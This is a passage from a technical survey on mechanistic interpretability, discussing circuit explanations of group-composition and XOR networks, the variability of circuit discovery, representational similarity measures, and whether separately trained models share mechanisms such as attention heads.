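The last change, replacing ReLU with the absolute value, also reduced the loss in both cases. Stander and colleagues had considered this a strange property that only cosets explained. Wu and colleagues found a more general reason. ReLU of $x$ equals $x/2 + |x|/2$, and in these circuits the $x/2$ terms add up to zero, so the change roughly doubles a signal that was already correct. The tests could have refuted the coset explanation, but passing them is only weak evidence for it.

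### How ρ-sets combine the two explanations

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$ and found both patterns in all of them. Each neuron's weights came from a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had reported, and were nearly constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had reported. So the two earlier groups were probably disagreeing about the same kind of network.

Wu and colleagues introduced the ρ-set to combine the two patterns. A ρ-set is a finite set of vectors that each matrix of a representation $\rho$ permutes. For example, the 24 permutations of four objects can be represented as the rotations and reflections of a tetrahedron. Each one moves corners onto corners, so the four corners form a ρ-set. For the standard representation of $S_5$, the corresponding ρ-set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

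Each neuron belongs to a pair of vectors $v$ and $v'$ from the set. All the neurons in a circuit also share a reference vector $r$. For inputs $a$ and $b$, the neuron's activity is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big[v^{\top}\rho(a)\,r - r^{\top}\rho(b)\,v'\big]$$

and its output weight for the answer $c$ is $-v^{\top}\rho(c)\,v'$. The two terms in the brackets cancel when the combination $ab$ carries $v'$ to $v$. If the neuron is active, $ab$ therefore does something else with $v'$, and the output weight most strongly lowers the scores of answers that do carry $v'$ to $v$. Those answers form a coset, so this is the elimination that Stander and colleagues described. But the weights come from the matrices of one representation, which cosets alone don't explain. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's weights for one input have the ρ-set form exactly when they both come from a single representation and are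 constant on cosets.

*Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the two accounts and notes a link between ρ-sets and its own analysis. Later theory supports part of their result. In He and colleagues' theorem on group composition, a neuron could in principle mix the entries of its representation's matrices in any proportions, but training drives it to a mixture determined by two vectors, as in the formula above. The theorem doesn't require those vectors to come from a finite set.

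### Scoring an explanation with a proof

Wu and colleagues also wanted a better test than altering the network, so they wrote a program that uses the explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy:

1. It builds an ideal network that follows the ρ-set formula exactly, using vectors taken from the trained network.
2. It computes the margin by which the right answer wins in the ideal network.
3. It calculates how far the trained network's scores could be from the ideal ones.
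4. It counts the questions on which the margin is larger than this possible error.

The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, because a bad explanation only makes the possible error too large for the guarantee to be useful. Running the network on all 120 × 120 = 14,400 questions would give the exact accuracy without any explanation, so the explanation has to make the calculation faster. It does this in the second step, where the program needs to compute the margin only once because the ideal network's scores depend only on $a^{-1}cb^{-1}$, which makes the margin the same for every question. Wu and colleagues call the result a compact proof, since a shorter calculation is a shorter proof.

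The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every question, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. A similar program based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network, though Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made its bounds looser than necessary.

The other 55 networks still answer correctly, since checking every question gave a mean accuracy of 100%, but we lack a good explanation of how they do it. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 visibly broke the formula. In some, the reference vector differed from neuron to neuron, and in others some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The average guarantee was 50.4% over all 100 networks and 91.7% over the 55 that fit the formula (a different group of 55), so it was close to zero for the 45 that didn't. About ten networks therefore seem to fit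 the formula but have a guarantee below 95%, perhaps because the program's estimate of the error is too cautious.

Wu and colleagues could only suggest explanations for the 45 networks. Those with varying reference vectors had a higher loss and larger weights, so training may have left them at a poor solution. Those with missing pairs may be approximating the full sum, much as Yip and colleagues' networks approximate an integral. It is unknown whether these networks use a flawed version of the same mechanism or a different one. This is a large gap for one of the field's best-studied tasks, and it limits any claim about what all networks trained on $S_5$ have in common.

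### Counting the explanations in a small network

The dispute over $S_5$ involved a few explanations that people happened to think of. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) instead studied networks small enough that they could search exhaustively for explanations. They borrowed the term "identifiability" from statistics to describe whether the evidence and the chosen criteria leave only one explanation.

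Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. There is more than one way to build XOR from simpler logic gates, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

They followed the field's two usual strategies. The first looks for a circuit and then interprets it. A circuit counts as perfect if it gives the same answers as the whole network when the rest of the network is removed. An interpretation assigns a logic gate to each neuron in the circuit and is valid if the neurons' activity always matches what the gates would compute. The network contained 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

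The second strategy starts from an algorithm and looks for neurons that carry it out. Researchers test a mapping between the two by setting one of the algorithm's intermediate values to what it would be on another input, making the matching change in the neurons, and comparing the algorithm's output with the network's. A mapping is perfect if the outputs always agree. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found perfect mappings for both, 159 in total after leaving out any that a broader mapping already covered.

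The totals make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. But a network can contain spare routes, so all 85 circuits can be sufficient at once. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from a little noise added in training, so many gates can fit a neuron's activity. The more serious result is that two different algorithms both passed a test meant to reveal which one the network uses.

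As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training networks on the harder task of learning several logic gates at once somewhat reduced the number of explanations for each gate, up to about four gates. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also reports that wider layers produce more equivalent circuits and that simpler tasks leave more redundancy, while methods that encourage sparse networks make little difference.

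How this applies to language models is unclear, since they are far larger but also have to do far more. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in larger models but want someone to demonstrate that it does. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

### Circuits that change while the model stays the same

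No one can list every circuit in a language model, so researchers repeatedly search one fixed model for circuits and compare the results. They usually measure overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no connections.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, distinguish two reasons why the results vary. First, the results depend on which prompts are sampled, because a component that matters for one prompt may hardly matter for another. In GPT-2 Small, importance scores varied widely between prompts even when the researchers computed them exactly. Second, the results depend on the method, such as how the search disturbs a component or combines scores across prompts. More data can reduce the variation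 from sampling but can't show which method is right.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, changed only the inputs. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of tokens, which were common in some searches and rare in others. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, and the circuits for rare tokens were systematically larger. But connections that appeared only in the rare-token circuits also helped with common tokens, and those that appeared only in the common-token circuits also helped with rare ones. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues concluded that the search returns one of many interchangeable circuits.

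They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. With the same procedure, they then found circuits that differed in function as well as structure. This makes their negative result more convincing, but that result concerns connections between whole components and could miss differences at a finer scale.

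In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for circuits in five models on six tasks, varying the size of the parts and the search method. When the parts were attention heads and whole MLP blocks (the layers of neurons between attention layers), 88.6% of the parts in a typical prompt's circuit appeared in the circuits for at least half of that task's prompts. When the parts were single neurons, the figure was 3.9%. But the larger parts weren't specific to the task. With one of the two search methods, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Whether a model seems to have one stable mechanism for a task therefore depends heavily on the size of the parts.

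The most extensive comparison of methods, Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), also gave the most discouraging result. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would file the same statement about a model under the EU's AI Act. Mahale searched GPT-2 Small for the circuit behind indirect object identification and obtained results from 7,561 combinations of settings taken from published software. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. About 48% of the circuits pointed to the early layers and 44% to the late ones.

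Circuit size accounts for much of this. About a third of the settings returned circuits with 10 connections and over a quarter returned circuits with 10,000, and two circuits of such different sizes can overlap by at most 0.1%. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs still pointed to different parts of the model.

Mahale denies that these are interchangeable circuits for one mechanism, because they got different prompts right, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.015. But some of the smallest circuits were correct only about half the time, so they may have failed to capture the model's mechanism. Makou and colleagues used one search method and Mahale used many, so both results could be correct.

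Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a small Qwen model about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing, which would usually count as good evidence that the selected neurons help produce the answer. But giving the selected neurons the values they had on questions about other capitals also changed almost nothing, because their activity hardly varied from question to question. The model's performance depends on these neurons being at their usual level, but there's no evidence that they carry information about which capital is right.

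In a second experiment, Yavuz used questions that require two facts, such as linking *The Lion King* to Simba and Simba to Scar. Copying in the activity of 12 neurons from a simpler question, whose answer is Simba, could make a model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group had this effect, two non-overlapping subsets could each produce it. Such pairs were more common when the model had been less confident, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

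Some differences between circuits may come from the model rather than from the search that found them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits from different variants of a task often worked poorly on one another's examples, and takes this as evidence that a model can use different mechanisms within one task. Testing each circuit on the other's inputs can help distinguish these two sources of difference, which comparing the circuits' structure can't do.

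### Separating the search from the models

All these studies of language models compared circuits from the same trained model. They don't directly measure how much training runs differ, but they affect how to interpret a comparison between runs. Suppose circuits from two models trained with different seeds have an overlap of 0.2. If repeated searches on one of the models also give circuits with an overlap of 0.2, the comparison is no evidence that the two models learned different mechanisms.

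High overlap between circuits can also be misleading. Li and Subramani found that two search methods gave circuits for the same task with an average overlap of 0.23, while one of those methods gave circuits for different tasks with an overlap of 0.56. That method evidently tends to select the same components whatever the task, so it could make two models look alike for reasons unrelated to the behavior. A fair comparison between models therefore needs repeated searches on each model, and preferably searches on an unrelated task too.

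Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a way to control some of the sampling variation. They delete a random share of the examples, run the search, and repeat this many times. A component stays in the circuit if nearly every run includes it and stays out if nearly every run excludes it. Otherwise the method makes no decision. If each run deletes a share $p$ of the examples and a decision needs more than a share $\tau$ of the votes, then with high confidence it will survive any

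$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or replacements in the original set of examples. With $p = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.95$, that is five changes. In language models, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones with the same or better accuracy. But the guarantee applies to one search method at one level of detail. Two methods could each produce a certified circuit for the same model, and the circuits could still disagree.

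### Stricter criteria or several explanations

One response is to demand more of an explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) considers a model with two parallel pathways, each sufficient on its own. A circuit with either pathway reproduces the behavior, so reproducing the behavior isn't enough to single out one circuit. In this case, only one explanation remains if it must also match the effects of disturbing single components. Méloux and colleagues suggest a broader requirement, that an explanation account for all of a network's internal states and justify leaving anything out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different account.

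Defenders of circuit research can also point out that causal tests vary in quality. The tests on $S_5$ were weak because rival explanations predicted the same results. Zhong and colleagues' single-circle experiment was better because the clock and pizza accounts made different predictions. A test like this can favor one explanation over another, but it does not rule out explanations that nobody has proposed.

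Others accept that a network can have several good explanations. An account of what a network computes needn't conflict with an account of which neurons carry out the computation, and physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. These views resolve some of the disagreement, but not the conflict between explanations in the XOR result, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations at the same level and with the same purpose.

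Even for a pragmatist, explanations that fit one network equally well may differ in what they suggest about other networks. Networks learned the standard representation of $S_5$ more often than standard-sign, which has the same number of dimensions. The matrix explanation does not account for this, but the ρ-set explanation offers a likely reason. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for standard-sign, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for standard and 100 for standard-sign.

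## What makes two mechanisms the same

Zhong and colleagues and McCracken and colleagues examined the same published networks, and they largely agree on what the neurons do. McCracken and colleagues conclude that the pizza network's neurons carry out the common algorithm "despite their low level differences with clocks". Zhong and colleagues consider the pizza a separate algorithm because of differences of that kind. The two groups apply different standards of sameness, so more data about the neurons wouldn't settle the disagreement.

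### Five standards

Here are five standards people use, roughly from strict to loose. The third row mentions a causal graph, which lists the intermediate results a network computes and shows which ones depend on which others.

| Two networks are the same if they share | What this ignores | Clock and pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, up to relabeling | The order of the units | Different |
| Representations, up to a rotation or linear map | Which neurons carry the information, and how later layers use it | Depends on the layer |
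| A causal graph | How the neurons encode each intermediate result | Different: one multiplies, the other averages and takes absolute values |
| An abstract algorithm | The operations that carry out each stage | Same for McCracken and colleagues, different for Zhong and colleagues |
| An input-output function | Everything inside | Same answers, different scores |

The order is only rough. Two networks can have identical hidden representations and still give different answers because their later weights differ. So the second standard is a strict test of a network's states but doesn't cover how the network uses them.

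The second row depends on the layer even for idealized versions of the two algorithms. Suppose both use the same single frequency. They start with the same circle, so a linear map between their embeddings is perfect. Then the clock computes $\cos w(a+b)$ and $\sin w(a+b)$, while the pizza computes the midpoint. Over all 3,481 questions, the clock's two numbers are completely uncorrelated with the pizza's, and a linear map explains none of the variance. One step later the pizza has the clock's two numbers multiplied by $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$, and a linear map explains $8/\pi^2$ of the variance, or about 81%. The similarity goes from 100% to 0% to 81% within one pair of algorithms. (Trained networks may follow these ideals only loosely. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a pizza-like disc in the first layer of both transformers.)

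### How the similarity measures work

To compare two layers, researchers run both networks on the same $n$ inputs and record the activity in two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. They subtract the mean from each column. The simplest comparison is a linear fit, which predicts one layer from the other:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_B \lVert X - YB\rVert^2}{\lVert X\rVert^2}$$

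Here $B$ can be any matrix, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. One reasonable argument for allowing any invertible linear map is that if a network transforms its activity with such a map, the next layer can apply the inverse and the output stays the same.

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argued that a similarity measure that ignores every invertible linear map treats too many representations as the same. They proved that such a measure can't distinguish representations once a layer has as many independent neurons as there are test inputs. A linear map $B$ can then be fitted to one network's activations $Y$ so that $YB$ exactly matches the other network's activations $X$, whatever the two networks compute. Such measures also ignore how much activity varies along each direction, although networks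 trained from different starting weights tend to have similar directions of greatest variation.

The orthogonal Procrustes method allows only rotations and reflections. It scales both matrices to a total size of 1, giving $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$, and finds the rotation $R$ that brings them closest together. *Geometric Stability* (2026) gives the standard solution, which uses a singular value decomposition (a way of writing any matrix as a rotation, a stretch along each axis and another rotation):

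$$\tilde Y^{\top}\tilde X = U\Sigma V^{\top}, \qquad R = UV^{\top}, \qquad \text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\lVert \tilde X - \tilde Y R\rVert^2}{\lVert \tilde X\rVert^2 + \lVert \tilde Y R\rVert^2}$$

Because both matrices have size 1, the similarity equals the sum of the stretches in $\Sigma$. It is 1 if the two layers differ only by a rotation and an overall scale.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) doesn't align the layers at all. For each network, it makes a table of how similar every pair of inputs looks to that network, and then it compares the tables. In the linear version this reduces to

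$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert}$$

Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA could match corresponding layers of networks trained from different starting weights, where earlier measures failed. Neuroscientists use a closely related method called representational similarity analysis (RSA).

A single unusual input can ruin a CKA score, as Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved. Take two identical copies of a layer's activity and, in one copy, move the point for one input $x$ farther and farther away. The score falls toward

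$$\frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert x_i\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{D}$$

where $D$ estimates how many dimensions the activity really occupies. With 10,000 inputs, a point of typical length and $D = 25$, the limit is about 0.0005, although 9,999 of the points are where they were. The next layer may not even register the change, because its weights can be at right angles to the direction of the move. So a low CKA score by itself is poor evidence that two runs learned different mechanisms.

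Procrustes seems safer than CKA for measuring similarity. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tested measures against differences that ought to matter, such as the removal of important directions or a change in accuracy on unfamiliar data. Procrustes did consistently well, while CKA tracked accuracy on unfamiliar data poorly.

### Same function, different representation

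Even a perfect measure of representations might not reveal whether two networks compute the same thing. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyzed this problem exactly for two-layer linear networks, whose output is $W_2W_1x$. Replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $Q$, leaves the output unchanged, but the hidden layer can look completely different. To demonstrate this, they took a network that had learned where items belong in a hierarchy and rearranged its hidden activity into the shape of an elephant without changing its answers.

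They also moved networks at random among the solutions to a task and compared them along the way. How well one network's hidden layer predicted another's depended mostly on what kind of solution each network had, and only slightly on whether the two computed the same function. RSA scores between unconstrained solutions rose and fell unpredictably even though the networks' functions stayed fixed.

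Real networks rarely have arbitrary internal representations, so something must narrow the choice. Braun and colleagues showed that robustness to noise in the weights does this, while good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the input do not. For example, a network that multiplies $x$ by two weights in turn computes $6x$ whenever the product of the weights is 6. If random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ hits each weight, the expected squared error at $x=1$ is about $\sigma^2(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$. That is $12\sigma^2$ if both weights are $\sqrt 6$, but $3{,}600\sigma^2$ if they are 60 and 0.1. In larger networks, the solutions that best tolerate such noise all have the same table of similarities between inputs, which is completely determined by the task's data.

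This supports the convergence view, since training often favors small weights, which give this kind of robustness. But it makes convergence a consequence of how people train networks, and agreement in behavior doesn't guarantee it. Braun and colleagues' theorems also cover only linear networks, though they found similar trade-offs when they altered ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits. For instance, adding neurons with outgoing weights of zero changed the representation without changing the function, but made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights.

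Conversely, representations can match while the internal organization differs. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on handwritten digits with 20 seeds, then trained another 20 with an extra penalty that pushed each neuron to specialize in one digit. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. Compared with the ordinary networks, the specialized ones had statistically unchanged scores on RSA (0.958 and 0.961), CKA (0.976 for both) and Procrustes (0.950 and 0.941). But the sets of neurons they used for different digits overlapped less. On one measure, the overlap fell from 0.463 to 0.407, a clear but not huge difference.

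The three measures could hardly have detected this, because they are designed to be unaffected by rotations. A rotation can turn ten neurons that each respond to one digit into ten that each respond a little to every digit. But ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so in a real network it matters which neuron carries which information. Researchers who want to compare circuits need a measure that depends on how information is divided among neurons.

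*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity on every task derived from the input. Its apparent conflict with these results is mostly a matter of wording. The paper considers what someone could read out of a representation, and two layers that both preserve the whole input do support the same readouts. Braun and colleagues ask what the network's own later weights read out. It is safer to reason from outputs to representations. According to *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), if two networks' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference.

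### Comparing sets of implementations

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposed a way to tell whether two models use the same algorithm without first identifying either algorithm. In the paper, an interpretation is a high-level description of a model's computation, and an implementation is any model that fits that description. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

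They compare whole sets because Méloux and colleagues had shown that one circuit can have many interpretations and one interpretation many circuits. To allow for approximate equivalence, they define a distance between two interpretations $A_1$ and $A_2$:

$$d_{\text{interp}}(A_1, A_2) = d_H(I_1, I_2)$$

Here $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the sets of implementations, and $d_H$ is the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other. The interpretations are $\varepsilon$-equivalent if this distance is below $\varepsilon$.

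Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with a score called congruity:

1. In each model, find parts that don't affect its behavior on the task, and alter them to make a variant. The variant should still have the same interpretation.
2. Check whether the first model's representations are at least as close to its own variant's as to the second model's, after the best linear map. If so, add 1 to the total $s$. Do the same starting from the second model.
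3. Repeat $n$ times and compute $1 - |s/n - 1|$.

If the models are indistinguishable, each comparison is equally likely to go either way, so $s/n$ and the congruity are both about 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, $s/n$ is 2 and the congruity is 0.

They first tried this on transformers whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four that begin by sorting the list and two that look for duplicates without sorting. For each algorithm they made 100 transformers of various sizes, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between transformers with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and duplicate-finding groups, so it also reflected degrees of similarity. This is encouraging, but the test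 was easier than it would be with ordinary refits, because these transformers were trained to reproduce the intermediate steps of a given program.

Next they compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification, where earlier work had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and another in Pythia. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. That fits the earlier work, but the families also differ in training data and design. A better test would include two models from different families that are known to share an algorithm.

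In the last case study, Sun and Toneva compared two tasks inside GPT-2, predicting the next token and naming a word's part of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens. It was higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which they had expected to depend mainly on grammar, but not for articles and prepositions.

### What the theorems establish

Sun and Toneva also proved bounds that link interpretations to representations. Let $d_{\text{repr}}$ be the distance between two models' representations after the best linear map. Then

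$$d_{\text{interp}} \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{repr}} + 2\omega + \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ limits how much the models' outputs differ, and $\omega$ is the error in recovering a circuit's values from the representations. $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ limit how far each layer can be from a linear function of the output, and the output from a linear function of each layer. The most important terms are $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$, the greatest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation. Similar representations guarantee similar interpretations only when $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are small, so each interpretation must be detailed enough to restrict how it can be implemented. A loose description such as "adds by combining waves" would allow very different implementations.

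The bound in the other direction should show that different representations imply different interpretations. If two interpretations are $\varepsilon$-equivalent, then

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{d_{\text{repr}} - (\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta)}{L + 1}$$

where $L$ measures how strongly a change in the circuit can affect the representation. But a lemma in the paper's appendix states that $d_{\text{repr}}$ is never larger than $\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta$ under the same assumptions. The right-hand side is therefore never positive, and as stated the bound rules nothing out.

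Taking $\delta$ to be small assumes much of what is in dispute, because if the output nearly determines every layer, two models with the same output must have similar layers. This assumption fails for the idealized pizza algorithm, whose midpoint is uncorrelated with every score the network produces. Sun and Toneva's experiments support their method better than these theorems do.

Another of their theorems says that if an interpretation may use any level of detail, then any two models with the same outputs share an interpretation. One simple proof describes each model as a single step from input to output, which makes the descriptions identical. They also show that for any two such models, a third model can run both in parallel and average the results, and both of the original circuits correctly describe it. A comparison of algorithms therefore needs a fixed level of detail. In the congruity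 score, the choice of which parts to alter sets that level.

### Five axes of correspondence

Trott doesn't look for a single test of sameness. Physiologists classify brain cells by their function, their connections, their timing and the genes they express, and Trott suggests that researchers compare parts of language models along several axes in the same way:

| Axis | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
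| Functional | Heads that do X exist in all these models |
| Positional | They are about halfway through the layers |
| Developmental | They appear after 2 billion tokens of training |
| Relational | They are in the layer right after the heads that do Y |
| Configurational | They occupy the same region of weight space |

A finding can hold on one axis and fail on another. For example, previous-token heads are more consistent in when they appear than in where they appear. Induction heads do well on the first four axes. The relational axis is close to the causal-graph standard, but the developmental axis has no counterpart among the five standards. It concerns how a network acquired a mechanism, so two trained networks could be identical and still differ on it.

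One objection is that having the same function is enough to make two circuits the same. Trott partly agrees, calling shared function the minimal standard and probably the only strictly necessary one, but argues that agreement on the other axes should make us more confident that the circuits are the same. That seems right as a point about evidence, but whether two circuits share a function depends on how finely we describe it. The clock and the pizza both add modulo 59, but only the clock multiplies the coordinates of its inputs.

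### Does the purpose decide?

Whether two mechanisms count as the same arguably depends on the purpose of the comparison. A researcher can treat all accurate networks as the same if the goal is only to predict answers to ordinary questions modulo 59, but needs to know whether a network is a clock or a pizza to predict which answers will fail when it is damaged, because only the pizza has weak pairs.

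Editing a network requires a stricter standard of sameness. Suppose we copy the toy network that computes $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ and swap the copy's two units. Deleting the first unit in each network stops the original from responding to positive numbers and the copy from responding to negative ones. The two networks have the same mechanism by any sensible account, but transferring the edit from one to the other requires knowing which units correspond.

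A monitor that reads one network's internal activity will work on another only if their representations match. Braun and colleagues trained a linear decoder on a hidden layer and then moved the network through other solutions to the same task. The decoder quickly became inaccurate, although the network's function stayed the same. Anyone who knew the linear map between the old and new layers could repair the decoder, so for monitoring, two mechanisms may count as the same if a known map relates their representations.

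Someone who thinks there is one correct level would answer that our purposes decide which facts we care about but don't affect what a network computes, such as whether Model B multiplies its inputs. They could add that the right description is the coarsest one that still predicts the result of every intervention. By that standard, "adds by combining waves" is too coarse, since it doesn't predict which questions Model A gets wrong when only one circle remains. On this view, the collapse theorem shows only that we have to pick a level, and some levels are still better than others.

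This is a good answer, but a lot depends on which interventions "every intervention" includes. If it includes changes to single weights, only a full list of the weights passes, and almost no two runs share a mechanism. If it includes only changes to the input, the clock and pizza algorithms are the same mechanism. A defender could choose something in between, such as giving neurons the values they would have on another input. But Méloux and colleagues used that kind of intervention on their XOR network, and two different algorithms passed.

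It's hard to judge whether two mechanisms are the same without choosing which interventions matter, and that choice usually depends on a purpose. Once someone has chosen, whether the mechanisms are the same is a matter of fact. McCracken and colleagues, who group the clock and pizza mechanisms together, and Zhong and colleagues, who separate them, can therefore both be right if their purposes differ.

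## Whether separately trained language models share circuits

Researchers who compare language models trained from different seeds also have to decide what counts as the same, and they have mostly chosen criteria they can measure in many models at once. They compare which tokens attention heads attend to, when a kind of head forms, which neurons activate together, or whether one model's dictionary of features works on another. As Biderman and colleagues pointed out, work on complete circuits still mostly concerns a single model. Most of the evidence therefore concerns the parts of circuits rather than the connections between them.

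### Matching attention heads across 1,210 models

Bali and colleagues trained small language models in 24 configurations, 50 times each. The models had 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLP blocks, and were trained with either Adam or AdamW. The team also trained GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, 5 times with each optimizer, for a total of 1,210 models in 26 configurations.

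For any prompt, an attention head produces a table of weights. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is how much position $i$ draws on position $j$. Rows and columns mean the same thing in every model, so researchers can compare two heads' tables without first aligning the models. Bali and colleagues computed the stability of a head $h$ in one model, the anchor, as follows:

1. Pick a refit and a head $g$ in the same layer. Compute the cosine similarity between the two heads' tables on each of 100 prompts, and average the results.
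2. Do this for every head in that layer of the refit and keep the best average.
3. Repeat for all the other refits and average the best scores.

With $N$ refits and a set of prompts $P$, the score is

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\mathrm{sim}\big(A_h(p),\,A_g^{(n)}(p)\big)$$

A head scores 1 if every refit has a head that attends in exactly the same way.

In the configuration with 8 layers, 8 heads per layer and MLP blocks, trained with Adam, the average score was 1.0 in layer 1, fell to about 0.70 in layer 5, and rose again toward the output. The other deep configurations had a similar dip. In models with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was 40% to 80% of the way through, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was wider than in shallower models. Allowing a head to be matched with one in any layer raised the scores slightly but did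 not remove the dip. For most heads, the best match was at the same depth, though for heads in the middle layers it was more often a layer or so away.

### What a score of 0.70 means

Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads score above zero. Take one head that spreads its attention evenly over the current token and everything before it, and another that looks only at the previous token (or at itself, on the first token). On a prompt of $n$ tokens, their similarity is

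$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\dots+\frac{1}{n}\right)}$$

This is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. On the main prompts, which had about 15 to 80 tokens, this pair would score from 0.47 down to 0.25. So 0.70 is a much better match than two heads with plainly different jobs would get, though it's hard to say how good without a baseline for unrelated heads.

Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 words, which they attributed to more varied interactions between tokens. Some of the decline is probably due to the formula, which gives the same two heads a lower score on a longer prompt.

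Part of the dip may reflect variety among heads within the middle layers rather than differences between runs. Within a single model, heads in the early and late layers attended much like their neighbors, while heads in the middle layers were the most distinctive. A head in a layer where all the heads behave alike will have a good match in any refit, and the procedure allows several heads to share a partner. Subtracting the score for a randomly chosen partner in the same layer would separate the two effects.

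Attention tables show where a head attends but not what it copies from there, so two heads with identical tables could write different information into the residual stream. Conversely, one run could use two heads to do what a single head does in another run.

### Weight decay, importance and the residual stream

AdamW differs from Adam in how it applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Bali and colleagues tried AdamW because layers with larger query weights, which help determine which tokens an attention head attends to, tended to have less stable heads. In the 8-layer models, the correlation across layers between query weight size and head stability ranged from −0.84 to −0.03, depending on the configuration.

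With AdamW, heads were clearly more stable in the 8-layer and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLP blocks. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, hardly changed. This is good evidence that stability depends partly on training choices that barely affect performance. The result also fits Braun and colleagues' work on linear networks, where robustness to noise in the weights narrows the range of possible internal representations.

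Bali and colleagues then disabled each head of the anchor model in turn and measured how much perplexity rose. In later layers, disabling less stable heads tended to raise perplexity more. If this holds, the heads researchers most want to understand are the hardest to find again in another run. But each layer's correlation between stability and perplexity rise comes from only 8 to 16 heads, and with 8 heads a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant. Bali and colleagues describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy. In their abstract they report this pattern for deeper layers in general, but in a lay summary for the ICML conference they limit it to "some deeper layers".

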